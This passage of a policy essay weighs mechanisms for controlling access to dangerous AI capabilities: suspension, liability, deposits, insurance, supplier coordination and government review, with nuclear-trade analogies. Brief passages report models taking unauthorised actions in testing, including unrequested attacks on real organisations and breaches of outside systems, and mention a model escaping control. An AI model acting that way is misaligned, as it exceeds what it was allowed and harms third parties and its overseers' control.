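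A short suspension that ends automatically unless an independent reviewer extends it would allow for both. In the standing example, suspending an honest recipient for a week loses about 0.02 units, while suspending a misuser prevents about 11.5, so suspension is worthwhile even if the holder is only 1% sure that a recipient is a misuser. But at that level of suspicion, 99 of every 100 recipients it suspends are honest, so the review has to be quick. The holder can also reduce honest recipients' losses by leaving a less dangerous version available during the suspension, as Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout the June shutdown.

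## Prices, liability and deposits

Recall prevents further harm, but it gives recipients little reason to be careful beforehand. Prices, deposits and damages can give them one, but only if they have something to lose. And a holder that sells a dangerous capability for profit may earn more as fear of it grows.

### Selling to buyers who fear one another

People who don't win an ordinary auction lose nothing, but when the object is a weapon, they may lose a great deal, depending on who wins. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out how a seller can earn the most from such a sale.

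In an example with two possible buyers, A and B, everyone knows what each outcome is worth to each buyer. A values the object at 10 and B values it at 4. B loses 30 if A gets it, and A loses 6 if B does.

| Outcome | Combined value to A and B | A pays | B pays | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to nobody | 0 | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Sell to B | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Sell to A | 10 − 30 = −20 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

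The seller does best by keeping the object and charging both buyers. Keeping it is also efficient, since selling to either buyer would do more harm than good.

A and B each pay to avoid what the seller will do if they refuse to take part. If B refuses, the seller sells the object to A for just under 10 and B loses 30, so B will pay up to 30 to prevent that sale. If A refuses, the seller sells to B for just under 4, so A will pay up to 6. Because the loss from refusing depends on the seller's own rules, the seller can charge people who receive nothing.

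The same threats explain the other rows. B would pay 34 for the object: 4 for its use and 30 to keep it from A. A would then pay nothing, because A loses 6 anyway. In every row, revenue equals 36, the sum of the largest losses the buyers could suffer, plus the outcome's combined value to the buyers. A fully informed seller therefore earns most from whichever outcome is best for the buyers as a group.

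A and B would both be better off if they both refused, because the seller would then keep the object and charge nothing. But once B has refused, A can gain a little by buying at just under 10, so an agreement to refuse may break down unless the buyers can pay each other to keep it.

All of this works only if the seller can commit to keeping its promises and carrying out its threats. After collecting 36, the seller still has the object and could sell it to A for another 10. B would foresee this and would not pay 30 for a promise not to sell. And if B refused to pay, the seller would rather reopen talks with B, who would pay up to 30, than carry out its threat to sell to A for 10.

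Destroying the object makes the promise believable. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006) extends the analysis to cases where the seller's own possession of the object can affect the buyers. The seller may destroy the object if nobody buys it, or threaten to destroy it if a buyer does not take part.

Jehiel and colleagues had Ukraine in mind. It had inherited a nuclear arsenal from the Soviet Union, including 176 intercontinental missiles, and agreed to give it up. In 1994, the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million. Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Neither the United States nor Russia needed the weapons, but both feared that someone else would get them. Ukraine also had a financial reason to give them up, since by one estimate a working arsenal would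 have cost it more than $5 billion a year.

Ukraine also lost its leverage when it gave up its nuclear weapons. As part of the deal, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, and Russia broke that promise in 2014 by annexing Crimea. A holder that gives up a capability in return for future benefits needs some other way to make sure it gets them.

### What a seller cannot learn from prices

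In a second version of the model, each buyer privately knows what the object is worth to it and how much harm its ownership would do to others. Suppose there are two buyers, and both figures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller earns most by selling to whoever values the object more, provided that value is at least 0.75. Even buyers with no chance of winning pay 0.375, and the seller's average revenue is about 1.11. If nobody feared the sale, the cut-off would be 0.5 and the average revenue would be 0.42.

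The seller can't rely on what buyers say about the harm they would cause. That harm falls on others and doesn't change what the object is worth to the buyer, so a buyer would report whatever improved its chances. The seller has to use the average harm instead. It might sell to a buyer who values the object at 0.8 and would do 1 unit of harm, for an overall loss of 0.2. It would then turn away a buyer who values the object at 0.7 but would do only 0.1 units of harm, forgoing a gain of 0.6. A high price therefore doesn't screen out dangerous buyers.

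*Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1999) considers buyers who privately know how much they would suffer if someone else won. If the seller has to sell and each buyer submits a single bid, the seller earns most from a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each buyer bids what the object is worth to it plus the loss it expects if it doesn't win. In the first example, B would bid 34 and A would bid 16, so B would win and pay 16. This is the less harmful of the two sales, but B would be buying mainly to avoid the loss it expects if A wins.

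A seller that maximises revenue is a poor model of a public-spirited holder. The 36 units are a transfer from the buyers to the seller, not a gain to society. A holder that cared about A and B could keep the object and charge nothing. Revenue also rises with the losses that buyers fear. If B stood to lose 60 instead of 30, the seller would earn 66, so the seller has a reason to seek out dangerous customers. The model also includes only harm to people who can bid, whereas most victims of misuse have never dealt with the holder.

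The analysis is more useful to governments that want to pay a holder not to sell. In the example, a little over 10 would compensate the seller for not selling to A. But the analysis assumes the seller has only one object to sell. An AI company can sell access to the same model many times, so it would need compensation for every customer it turned away.

### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

Liability makes people pay for harm after they cause it, while regulation sets rules in advance. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). Liability lets people use what they know about their own risks to decide how careful to be, but it deters them less if they can't pay or if victims can't identify them. Regulation avoids this problem but often imposes one rule on people whose risks differ.

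Suppose two companies could each spend 2 units on a precaution that prevents all accidents. Without it, expected harm is 5 units at one company and 1 unit at the other. Total costs and harm are lowest, at 3 units, if only the riskier company takes the precaution. Full liability achieves this because each company compares the cost of the precaution with the harm it expects to cause. A regulator that couldn't tell the companies apart would require the precaution of both, for a total of 4. But if each company could pay only a third of the damages, liability would lead neither to take the precaution, and the total would be 6. Shavell found that combining a minimum standard for everyone with liability, which makes the riskiest do more, can be better than using either alone.

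A company is *judgment-proof* if it has too little money to pay the damages a court might award. In the inspection game, a recipient that gains 1 unit from misuse and faces a penalty of 4 behaves well if the holder inspects more than 20% of the time. If the holder can collect at most 0.25 units, the required rate rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%.

Judgment-proof companies also have less reason to avoid accidents. Suppose a company can spend 1 unit to remove a 1% chance of an accident that would do 500 units of harm. The precaution prevents 5 units of harm on average. But a company with 50 units of assets can't lose more than 50, so the precaution saves it only 0.5 units on average. The company would need at least 100 units of assets for the precaution to be worthwhile to it.

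### Deposits, insurance and bonds

A deposit avoids the problem by collecting the money first. If the recipient with 0.25 units finds a backer to put up another 3.75, the total at stake is 4 and the required inspection rate falls back to 20%. The backer also has a reason to check the recipient before risking any money.

Honest recipients get their deposits back, but whoever puts up the money can't use it in the meantime. In the standing example, an honest recipient gains 1 unit. Tying up a deposit of 3.75 units for ten months at 10% a year costs about 0.31 of that, and a 10% chance of losing the deposit by mistake would cost another 0.38 on average. An independent body should hold the deposits and pay any forfeited money to victims, because a holder that could keep the money would profit from false accusations.

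Deposits can't deter the most determined misusers without shutting out almost everyone else. With a 20% chance of inspection, deterring a misuser who expects to gain 50 units would take a deposit of 200.

Compulsory insurance is better suited to carelessness. An insurer that could pay 500 units in damages would charge the accident-prone company at least 5 units for cover, but very little if the company took the precaution, so the company would gain by spending 1 unit on it. This works only if the insurer can check whether the company took the precaution. Otherwise it will charge the same price either way, and the company will lose even the weak incentive it had. Policies also generally exclude harm that the policyholder causes on purpose, so insurance might cover a company that carelessly lets a thief use its account, but it would not deter a policyholder from deliberate misuse.

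In late 2025, several US insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A recipient that relies on ordinary business insurance may therefore have no cover for an AI accident.

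Vague policies can also leave insurers covering risks they never priced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of the September 2001 terrorist attacks, after which the market for terrorism insurance froze. Insurers returned once the US government agreed to share the largest losses. The paper recommends that insurers start pricing AI catastrophes before a similar shock.

Private insurance has limits, however. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) assumes that insurers could cover most or all of about $20 billion in damages. For extreme risks that ordinary insurance can't cover, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose their money, which helps pay for the damage. In effect, investors provide the deposit. If they thought the disaster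 had a 1% chance of happening each year, they would want about 5 units a year in extra interest on a 500-unit bond.

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) describes a version for present-day AI, in which developers of riskier or less predictable systems would pay investors more. This would reward safety if investors could judge it. But they have almost no record of AI disasters to learn from, so early prices would be little better than guesses.

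### How nuclear operators pay for accidents

For decades, the main international conventions on nuclear power have made the operator of a plant liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and have required it to have insurance or other financial security. Victims generally can't sue the plant's suppliers, so they don't have to work out which company caused the accident, and the suppliers don't all have to insure against the same disaster.

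The United States gets a similar result from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site with a large reactor. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. They pay in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the owners' payments together provide roughly $16 billion. If that isn't enough, Congress decides what to do.

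No accident has required money from the shared layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Japan's experience suggests $16 billion might not be enough for a much worse accident. Japanese law required financial security of ¥120 billion for the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Compensation for the 2011 disaster there has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the operator could pay it only with government support.

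Sharing the excess makes more money available to victims and gives each operator a reason to care about the safety of the others. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes a similar scheme that would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages the responsible company couldn't pay. But there are far fewer frontier AI companies than reactors, so a large enough disaster could bankrupt all of them.

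### Making the holder pay

An AI company that controls access to a dangerous model is in much the same position as a nuclear operator. It chooses the recipients, can monitor them, and usually has more money than they do. Liability would also make open access less attractive. The laboratory in the first section gained by admitting everyone because it bore only 1% of the harm. It would lose money if it bore more than about 2%.

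But full liability can also block programmes that do far more good than harm. With vetting, monthly audits and recall, the programme in the standing example produces about 940 units of benefit and 100 of harm. A holder that collected a tenth of the benefit and paid for all the harm would earn 94 and pay 100, so it would cancel a programme worth about 840 units to society. If it bore only a tenth of the harm, it would go ahead but spend too little on vetting, because it would pay for all the checks and get only a tenth of the gain.

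One alternative is *negligence*, which makes a holder pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts accepted the vetting and audits as reasonable care, the holder would have good reason to carry them out and could then run the programme without paying for the remaining harm. But courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for a new technology.

### The dispute over strict liability for AI

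*Strict liability* makes people pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. US courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a law that would apply it to frontier AI developers when they cause a catastrophe. The institute argues that such harm would be grave, that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk, and that a few companies profit from taking it.

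Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, adds that strict liability would spare courts from interpreting cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care. His main example is a test in which OpenAI ran a model with few safeguards, leading to breaches of at least four outside systems. One belonged to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Strict liability fits this case well because OpenAI was running the model itself. But Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage, not stolen data.

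The argument is weaker when someone else misuses the model. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner goes on to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under strict liability for all misuse, the developer would pay for the theft. A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, but courts would then have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in code counts, or only the ability to attack a power grid.

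Ramakrishnan's central objection is that developers would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit, so they would withhold useful abilities. Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil have answered that governments could subsidise activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer would get it whether or not its model wrote a given piece of security code, but would face liability for the code only if the model wrote it.

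Weil also argues that negligence offers no remedy if no known precaution could have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can decide that releasing the model was itself unreasonable. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

The risk of bankruptcy further complicates the choice between the two rules. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three levels of safety:

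| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic measures, because it can't lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced measures if they counted as reasonable care, since spending $50 million to avoid liability is better than an expected loss of $60 million. If a court accepted only the comprehensive measures, the developer would do better to take the basic measures and risk bankruptcy, and only a developer with at least $30 billion to lose would comply. This contradicts Ramakrishnan's view that negligence would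 also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures.

The largest AI companies are worth far more than that, but a big enough catastrophe would put them in the same position. This is a good reason for regulators to require the most important safety measures directly.

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) reach a similar conclusion about products such as self-driving cars. Making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can be worthwhile because it discourages them from giving AI too much autonomy. But when research targets extreme risks, for which full liability is impractical, no liability rule achieves full efficiency. In the 2026 version, published in the *Economic Journal*, they find that regulation limiting those risks can do better.

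Courts could also award punitive damages when an accident does modest harm but could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, as an essay in Noema proposes. If a fault causes 20 small accidents for every disaster that does 500 units of harm, adding 25 units to the damages for each small accident would collect the 500 units from a company that could never pay them all at once. This works only if small accidents come before the disaster, and a careful misuser may cause none.

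Other scholars would apply different rules to different harms. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue supports liability without fault for physical injuries from AI products such as autonomous vehicles, partly because insurers can cover separate accidents. Insurers would find it much harder to cover one attack that hit thousands of companies at once. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu would keep fault as the general rule but require transparency and disclosure to make fault easier for victims to prove.

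Liability can also discourage safety work. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) points out that when a developer builds a filter to block harmful content, every failure of the filter could count as a malfunction under an influential summary of US product law. Strict liability would then penalise the developer for adding the filter, however good it was. Ramakrishnan warns that liability under either rule gives companies a reason not to look for risks, because their own tests can become evidence against them.

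Liability may encourage developers to publish model weights, because victims may never find out which model an attacker used if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. A company that hosts its model may have records of the attacker's use. Negligence law offsets this incentive somewhat, because a court could treat publishing the weights without good reason as careless. A regulator could also charge a fee at release, based on the expected harm. The fee would not depend on tracing an attack, but the regulator would have to estimate the harm in advance.

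## Several suppliers, and who decides

A supplier's vetting, audits, deposits and recall bind only the people who deal with that supplier. If one AI company refuses an applicant, the applicant can try another, and a state that dislikes one supplier's inspections can buy its reactor elsewhere. When several suppliers have the same capability, the most lenient one largely decides who gets it.

### The unilateralist's curse

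This can happen even if every supplier has good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several parties who could each release something dangerous, and who will do so if they judge that the benefits exceed the harm. If release would in fact be harmful, and each of N parties independently has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

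P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A single holder with a 5% chance of error makes a harmful release 5% of the time. With ten such holders, the chance that at least one does is 40%, and with 50 it is 92%. Even if the holders' estimates are right on average, the most optimistic holder decides for everybody, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought secrecy shut the public out of nuclear policy.

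The parties can share their evidence before anyone acts, but the evidence may itself be dangerous to share, and people often still disagree after seeing it. A party can also correct for the curse on its own, by re-estimating the value of release on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true value of a release and the error in each party's estimate both follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A lone party should release if its estimate is above 0. With two parties, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

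A simpler option is for the ten holders to follow a majority vote. At least six would then have to make the same mistake, which has a chance of about three in a million if their errors are independent. But AI companies use similar tests and have similar commercial interests, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. It is also unclear who should vote. Counting only those able to release the capability leaves out anyone who thought it too dangerous to develop, as well as the people it might harm.

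Voluntary restraint has worked before. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

The main objection to deferring to the majority is that people who defied it have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made the curse useful in the past. The Ellsberg case is also a weak guide to dangerous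 capabilities, because a leaked document about a war doesn't give its readers a weapon.

Misusers can improve their chances by applying to several suppliers. In the running example, one supplier's vetting lets in 10% of misusers. If five suppliers offer the same capability and run equally good but independent checks, a misuser who applies to all five has a 41% chance of being approved by at least one. If all ten misusers do this, about four get access instead of one, and the expected total falls from 440.5 to about −1,058.

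Each company should therefore be stricter than it would be alone. If each let through only about 2% of misusers, the five together would again admit about one misuser. Each would also refuse nearly a fifth of honest applicants, but almost all of these would get in elsewhere, and the total admitted would rise to about 490. Some people, such as freelancers without the usual documents, would still be shut out because every company would refuse them for the same reason. Companies could also warn one another about recipients they have caught misusing the capability, since known misuse is much stronger evidence than a refused application.

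### How competition loosens terms

Suppliers who compete for customers have a reason to be less strict. Suppose two companies each serve half of the 940 honest recipients in the standing example and monitor how they use the capability. Monitoring reduces each recipient's benefit by 0.2 units, so a company that stops monitoring can attract the other's 470 customers. If it collects a tenth of their benefit as profit, it gains 47 units. An unmonitored misuser does at most 500 units of harm, of which the company bears perhaps a hundredth, or 5 units. The other company then has to stop monitoring too, and both end up with the customers they started with but no monitoring for misuse.

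The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), finds this pattern in the sale of nuclear technology. India negotiated with Britain, Canada, France, the United States and the Soviet Union, and told each just enough about the others' offers to make it improve its own. It refused to put the facilities it imported under international safeguards. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device, using plutonium that it had produced with a Canadian reactor and reprocessing technology from the United States. (Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel.)

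Romania used the same tactics. Canada put together such a generous offer in the late 1960s that the head of its own nuclear company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978, Romania bought plutonium-separation equipment from a French firm that offered a lower price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor.

India's test persuaded the United States and the Soviet Union to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. Its members agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and to require inspections if they made an exception. France and West Germany joined under pressure. The group's decisions must be unanimous, so the most cautious member can block what the most lenient would allow.

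Requiring unanimous consent reverses the curse without removing it. If each of ten members has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless sale, the group will block about 40% of harmless sales. That may be acceptable for reprocessing plants, which few countries need, but a similar rule for AI models would shut out many honest users.

South Korea was an early test. It was considering nuclear weapons, and it wanted a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

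Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. The timing fits her explanation, but ten cases are too few to prove it, and the non-proliferation treaty and IAEA inspections also had an effect. The South Korean case is better evidence, because the diplomatic records show suppliers cancelling particular sales under pressure.

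The group never controlled every supplier. Pakistan stayed outside it, and Pakistani enrichment technology reached both North Korea and Iran. Gheorghe expected in 2019 that growing rivalry between the United States, China and Russia would weaken the group further. Enrichment plants are still much easier to restrict than AI models, because a plant takes years to build and nobody can copy one by downloading a file.

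### How quickly restrictions on AI lose force

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2024, using a different method, it had put the gap at about a year. Both estimates are for general ability, so the gap may differ for a specific skill such as attacking networks. At the end of 2026, the leading open models were still some months behind.

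Opponents of restriction think the gap matters even less for finding software flaws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites tests by the company Aisle. All eight models tested, including small, cheap open ones, detected the best-known flaw that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found in the operating system FreeBSD. But Aisle sells services for repairing flaws, and it gave the models the relevant code. An attacker usually has to search through far more code to find the relevant part.

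Attackers can also buy access to closed models from resellers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined automated hacking tools that security testers originally developed with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

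Resale gets around vetting, and one reseller can enable far more harm than a single misuser. In the standing example, an approved member who sold access to two misusers would enable 100 units of harm a month, more than the 94 units of benefit from all 940 honest recipients. A holder can make resale harder by limiting how much each account can do and by looking for accounts whose activity resembles that of many unrelated people.

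Stricter monitoring may also push attackers elsewhere. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid detection. If misuse falls after a company tightens its rules, the company can't tell whether the attackers gave up or moved to another model.

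### Restriction or resilience

If restrictions last only months, what people do in that time matters. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so more and more people can build one, and stopping them all would take increasingly intrusive control over computers and research. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thinks society should use it to become more resilient. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) had made a related case, distinguishing measures that avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them or repair the damage afterwards.

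Suppose attackers with a new capability do 100 units of harm a month, and defenders who work on fixing weaknesses can remove a tenth of those remaining each month, which reduces the harm in proportion. The table shows the total harm over two years.

| What defenders do | Attackers get the capability immediately | Attackers get it after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| Start repairs immediately | 920 | 649 |
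| Start repairs after three months | 1,191 | 891 |

In this example, resilience prevents about five times as much harm as delay. Immediate repairs cut total harm by 1,480 units, while a three-month delay without repairs cuts it by only 300. If a restriction also keeps the capability from defenders, who need it to start repairs, total harm is 891 units, only slightly less than the 920 that results from giving everyone the capability immediately.

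With repairs under way, delay still prevents another 271 units of harm, or 29% of what remains. This is a good reason to restrict a capability for a few months if defenders can use it in the meantime and honest users' losses are smaller than the harm prevented.

The case for relying on resilience alone also assumes that people will make the repairs. The NCSC said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, which is encouraging for resilience. Yet it had been recommending those practices for years, and the victims had not adopted them. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the agency's head, Richard Horne, blames weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". A few months' warning is unlikely to change such habits without money and pressure from regulators.

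The R Street Institute prefers wide access because defenders have an advantage over attackers. A bank can use a model to scan its own source code continuously, whereas an attacker usually sees the system only from outside. This is a real advantage for a well-staffed bank, but David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. In Landolt and colleagues' simulations, giving defenders a head start also worked better than simultaneous release.

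### The US arrangement of 2026

Someone has to decide how long a restriction lasts and who is exempt from it. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose the first partners itself. In June 2026, the US government began taking part in such decisions.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump signed an executive order that month under which the government could review the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials had not yet worked out the details.

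On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only customers the administration had approved could use it, about 20 at first. OpenAI didn't name them, so outsiders couldn't check whether they were the defenders who most needed the model. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and didn't cross its own risk threshold. The company accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but objected to making it "the long-term default". By August, Sol was OpenAI's general model.

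The order described reviewing whether a model was safe enough to release, but the government was now also deciding which customers could have it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. This seems right. Two weeks before OpenAI limited Sol, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer deciding whether to decline a voluntary review has to consider that the government could do the same to it, and will accept almost any condition it prefers to a shutdown.

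The arrangement also lacks protections that a licensing law would normally include, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers therefore can't prepare for the test, and rejected applicants can't tell whether the reason was security, politics or a mistake.

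The 30-day limit is more defensible. If open models trail by about three months, a full review uses up a third of the lead. Losing that much time to find a serious danger is reasonable, provided selected defenders can use the model during the review.

### The dispute over British testers

Other governments also want to examine the models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had normally tested new American models in advance. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when Kelly wrote.

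A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The official was explaining who should go first, and did not suggest that British testers were careless or untrustworthy.

The restriction lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarised a Telegraph report that the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change. Anthropic had meanwhile restricted the institute's access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

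A second group of testers can find problems that the first group misses. If two teams each have a 60% chance of noticing a serious problem, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 84%. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that a British institute testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 19 cases in which the models took unauthorised action, including attacks on real people and organisations that nobody had asked for. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

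Those attacks also show that testing carries its own risks. Each additional institution with an unreleased model is another place where the model could escape control or someone could steal it. This supports careful rules for testers, but it applies to American testers as much as to British ones.

Sharing a model with foreign testers doesn't require giving them a veto. One body can decide after hearing from several. This pools the evidence without letting the most optimistic or the most cautious body decide alone.

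### Developers, governments or independent bodies

No single decider does well on everything that matters:

| Who decides | Information | Accountability | Favouritism | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best and sees how its own customers use it, but not what they do elsewhere | Mainly to its owners | Tends to prefer large customers and existing partners | A few companies choose who can defend themselves |
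| Government | Has intelligence about attackers, but relies on developers for technical details | To courts, legislators and voters, if the rules are public | Can prefer political allies and its own country's firms | Adds control of AI to the powers a state already has |
| Independent body | Sees only what others must show it | Depends on who appoints and funds it | Has no products to sell, but may hire from the companies it oversees | Small, if it can't act without a court or regulator |

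Favouritism can arise without bad motives. The R Street Institute reports that many of the organisations in OpenAI's first group for GPT-5.5-Cyber were already partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Both companies may simply have picked the defenders with the most users. But the institute warns that when officials or large firms choose who gets access, companies will hire lawyers and lobbyists with money they could have spent on research and security.

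A developer faces an even harder problem when it chooses between countries. Suppose the government and the opposition in a divided country both ask for a model to protect their computers. A company in San Francisco has no special knowledge of which side deserves it, and neither side can vote the company out. A national government has more experience with such choices, but people in other countries can't vote it out either.

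It is probably best to divide the work. A legislature can set the criteria, since it answers to voters. Developers can check applicants and monitor use, because they have the data. An independent body can test those checks with fake applicants, publish the error rates and hear appeals. The government can keep an emergency power to suspend access, with a short time limit.

Giving every supplier a veto over every applicant would go too far. In the standing example, a second independent check nearly doubled the expected total, but a third would add less than 1 unit, because the benefit lost by turning away honest applicants would nearly offset the harm prevented. A third check would also add delay, which the example leaves out.

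Even a well-designed national system does not resolve disagreements between countries. If every developer obeys its own government, the country that judges a model most favourably will be the first to allow its release. Bostrom and colleagues identify this as the unilateralist's curse among nations. Butcher reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to seek common safety standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but that Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

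Any agreement would also need China, whose developers release many of the strongest open models. The United States and the Soviet Union ran the Nuclear Suppliers Group together for the last 15 years of the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China might likewise cooperate if both feared what criminals and terrorists could do with an open model. They would need to agree before a developer released that model, since neither government could recall it afterwards.

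## Matching the mechanism to the kind of harm

Suppliers that agree to restrict a capability still have to choose which restrictions to use. Four features of the capability largely determine which parts of a mechanism are worth including.

| Feature of the capability | What matters most |
|---|---|
| Harm is cumulative | Auditing and recall |
| Harm is one-shot | Vetting, a small group of recipients, a weaker version |
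| The holder can observe use | Auditing, penalties, staged trials |
| The holder can't observe use | Vetting, and checks at a later step that someone can observe |
| Recipients can copy it | Hosting it on the holder's computers, and agreement among suppliers before anyone releases it |
| Copying is hard | Recall, terms of return, limits on who may sell it |
| Defenders can prepare quickly | Priority for defenders, with a short restriction on everyone else |
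| Defenders need years | A longer restriction or a weaker version, and early funding for defences |

### When all the harm comes at once

With cumulative harm, monthly audits and recall raised the expected total in the standing example from 440.5 to about 841. If a misuser instead does all 500 units of harm on the first day, audits and recall come too late to prevent any of it. Unless the prospect of being caught deters the attack, the expected total stays at 440.5, minus the cost of the audits.

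If the misuser does 5,000 units of harm, the total falls to about −4,060. A test that passes 95% of honest applicants then has to pass fewer than about 1.9% of misusers for access to be worthwhile, because 940.5 units of benefit have to cover the harm from ten misusers who might each do 5,000. The original test passes 10%. The holder has several ways to respond:

| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Expected total |
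|---|---|---|---|
| Original vetting | 940.5 | 5,000 | −4,059.5 |
| Best pass mark on the same test | 543 | 126 | 417 |
| Two independent tests | 893 | 500 | 393 |
| Narrow programme for 200 known applicants | 200 | 50 | 150 |
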